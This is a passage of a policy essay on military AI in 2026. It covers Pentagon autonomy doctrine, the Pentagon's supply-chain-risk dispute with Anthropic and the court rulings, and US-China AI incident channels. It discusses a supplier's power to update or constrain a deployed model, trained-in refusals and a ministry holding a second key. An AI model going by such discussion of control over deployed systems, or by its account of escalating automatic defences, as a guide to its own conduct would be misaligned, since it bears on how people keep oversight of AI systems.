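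Other American decisions in 2026 make the assurance that a human is always in the loop more important. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September.

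Two days before that announcement, Hegseth had signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, legal reviews should take ten days, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules for firing. The drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March is a strong reason to hurry. But officials who have to justify every refusal will find it easier to approve, and the friendly jets lost over Kuwait the next day are a reason to keep some refusals easy. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the memo by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

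### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also set limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. The label lets the government exclude companies that might expose military systems to sabotage, and Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive it under one of those laws, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

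Each side stressed one half of the always/never problem. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail in the middle of an operation. The courts have split:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.
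- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

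On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

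The courts also differed on how much power a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the models it had deployed in national security systems. In the appeals case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate them after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought Anthropic was a risk because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning is legally awkward because it would make almost any AI supplier a risk, but it describes suppliers' technical power fairly accurately. State A's supplier has the same power, and a ministry that held a second key could stop the supplier from changing the model alone. The key would not remove refusals that the supplier had trained into the model, so the ministry would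 have to find those by testing before it relied on the model in a war.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. CSIS wants the government to own the software that directs its drones, partly so that no chief executive can interfere with it. Both concerns are reasonable. A supplier's refusal can protect a country from its own president, but nobody elected the supplier, and it could also withhold a defensive system for bad reasons. A legislature could write the limits into law, which would bind both the president and the supplier.

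### Agreements between the United States and China

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could launch because an AI-run warning system had reported an attack, or an automatic shield could shoot down a research rocket, without violating the statement.

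After a September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is unclear who would answer a call on the channel, how quickly they would answer, or whether the channel covers military systems.

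Whether such a channel could stop automatic defences from escalating would depend on its speed. In the earlier model of State A and State B, people took two minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, and a network that waited three minutes set off an average of 0.40 further responses for each false alarm. If a call to the other side cut the average checking time to one minute, that figure would fall to 0.09. A channel that takes an hour to reach the right official would be too slow for missiles, but it could still help with cyber incidents that unfold over days. For instance, State A might need to tell State B that the program attacking B's servers had escaped from a test.
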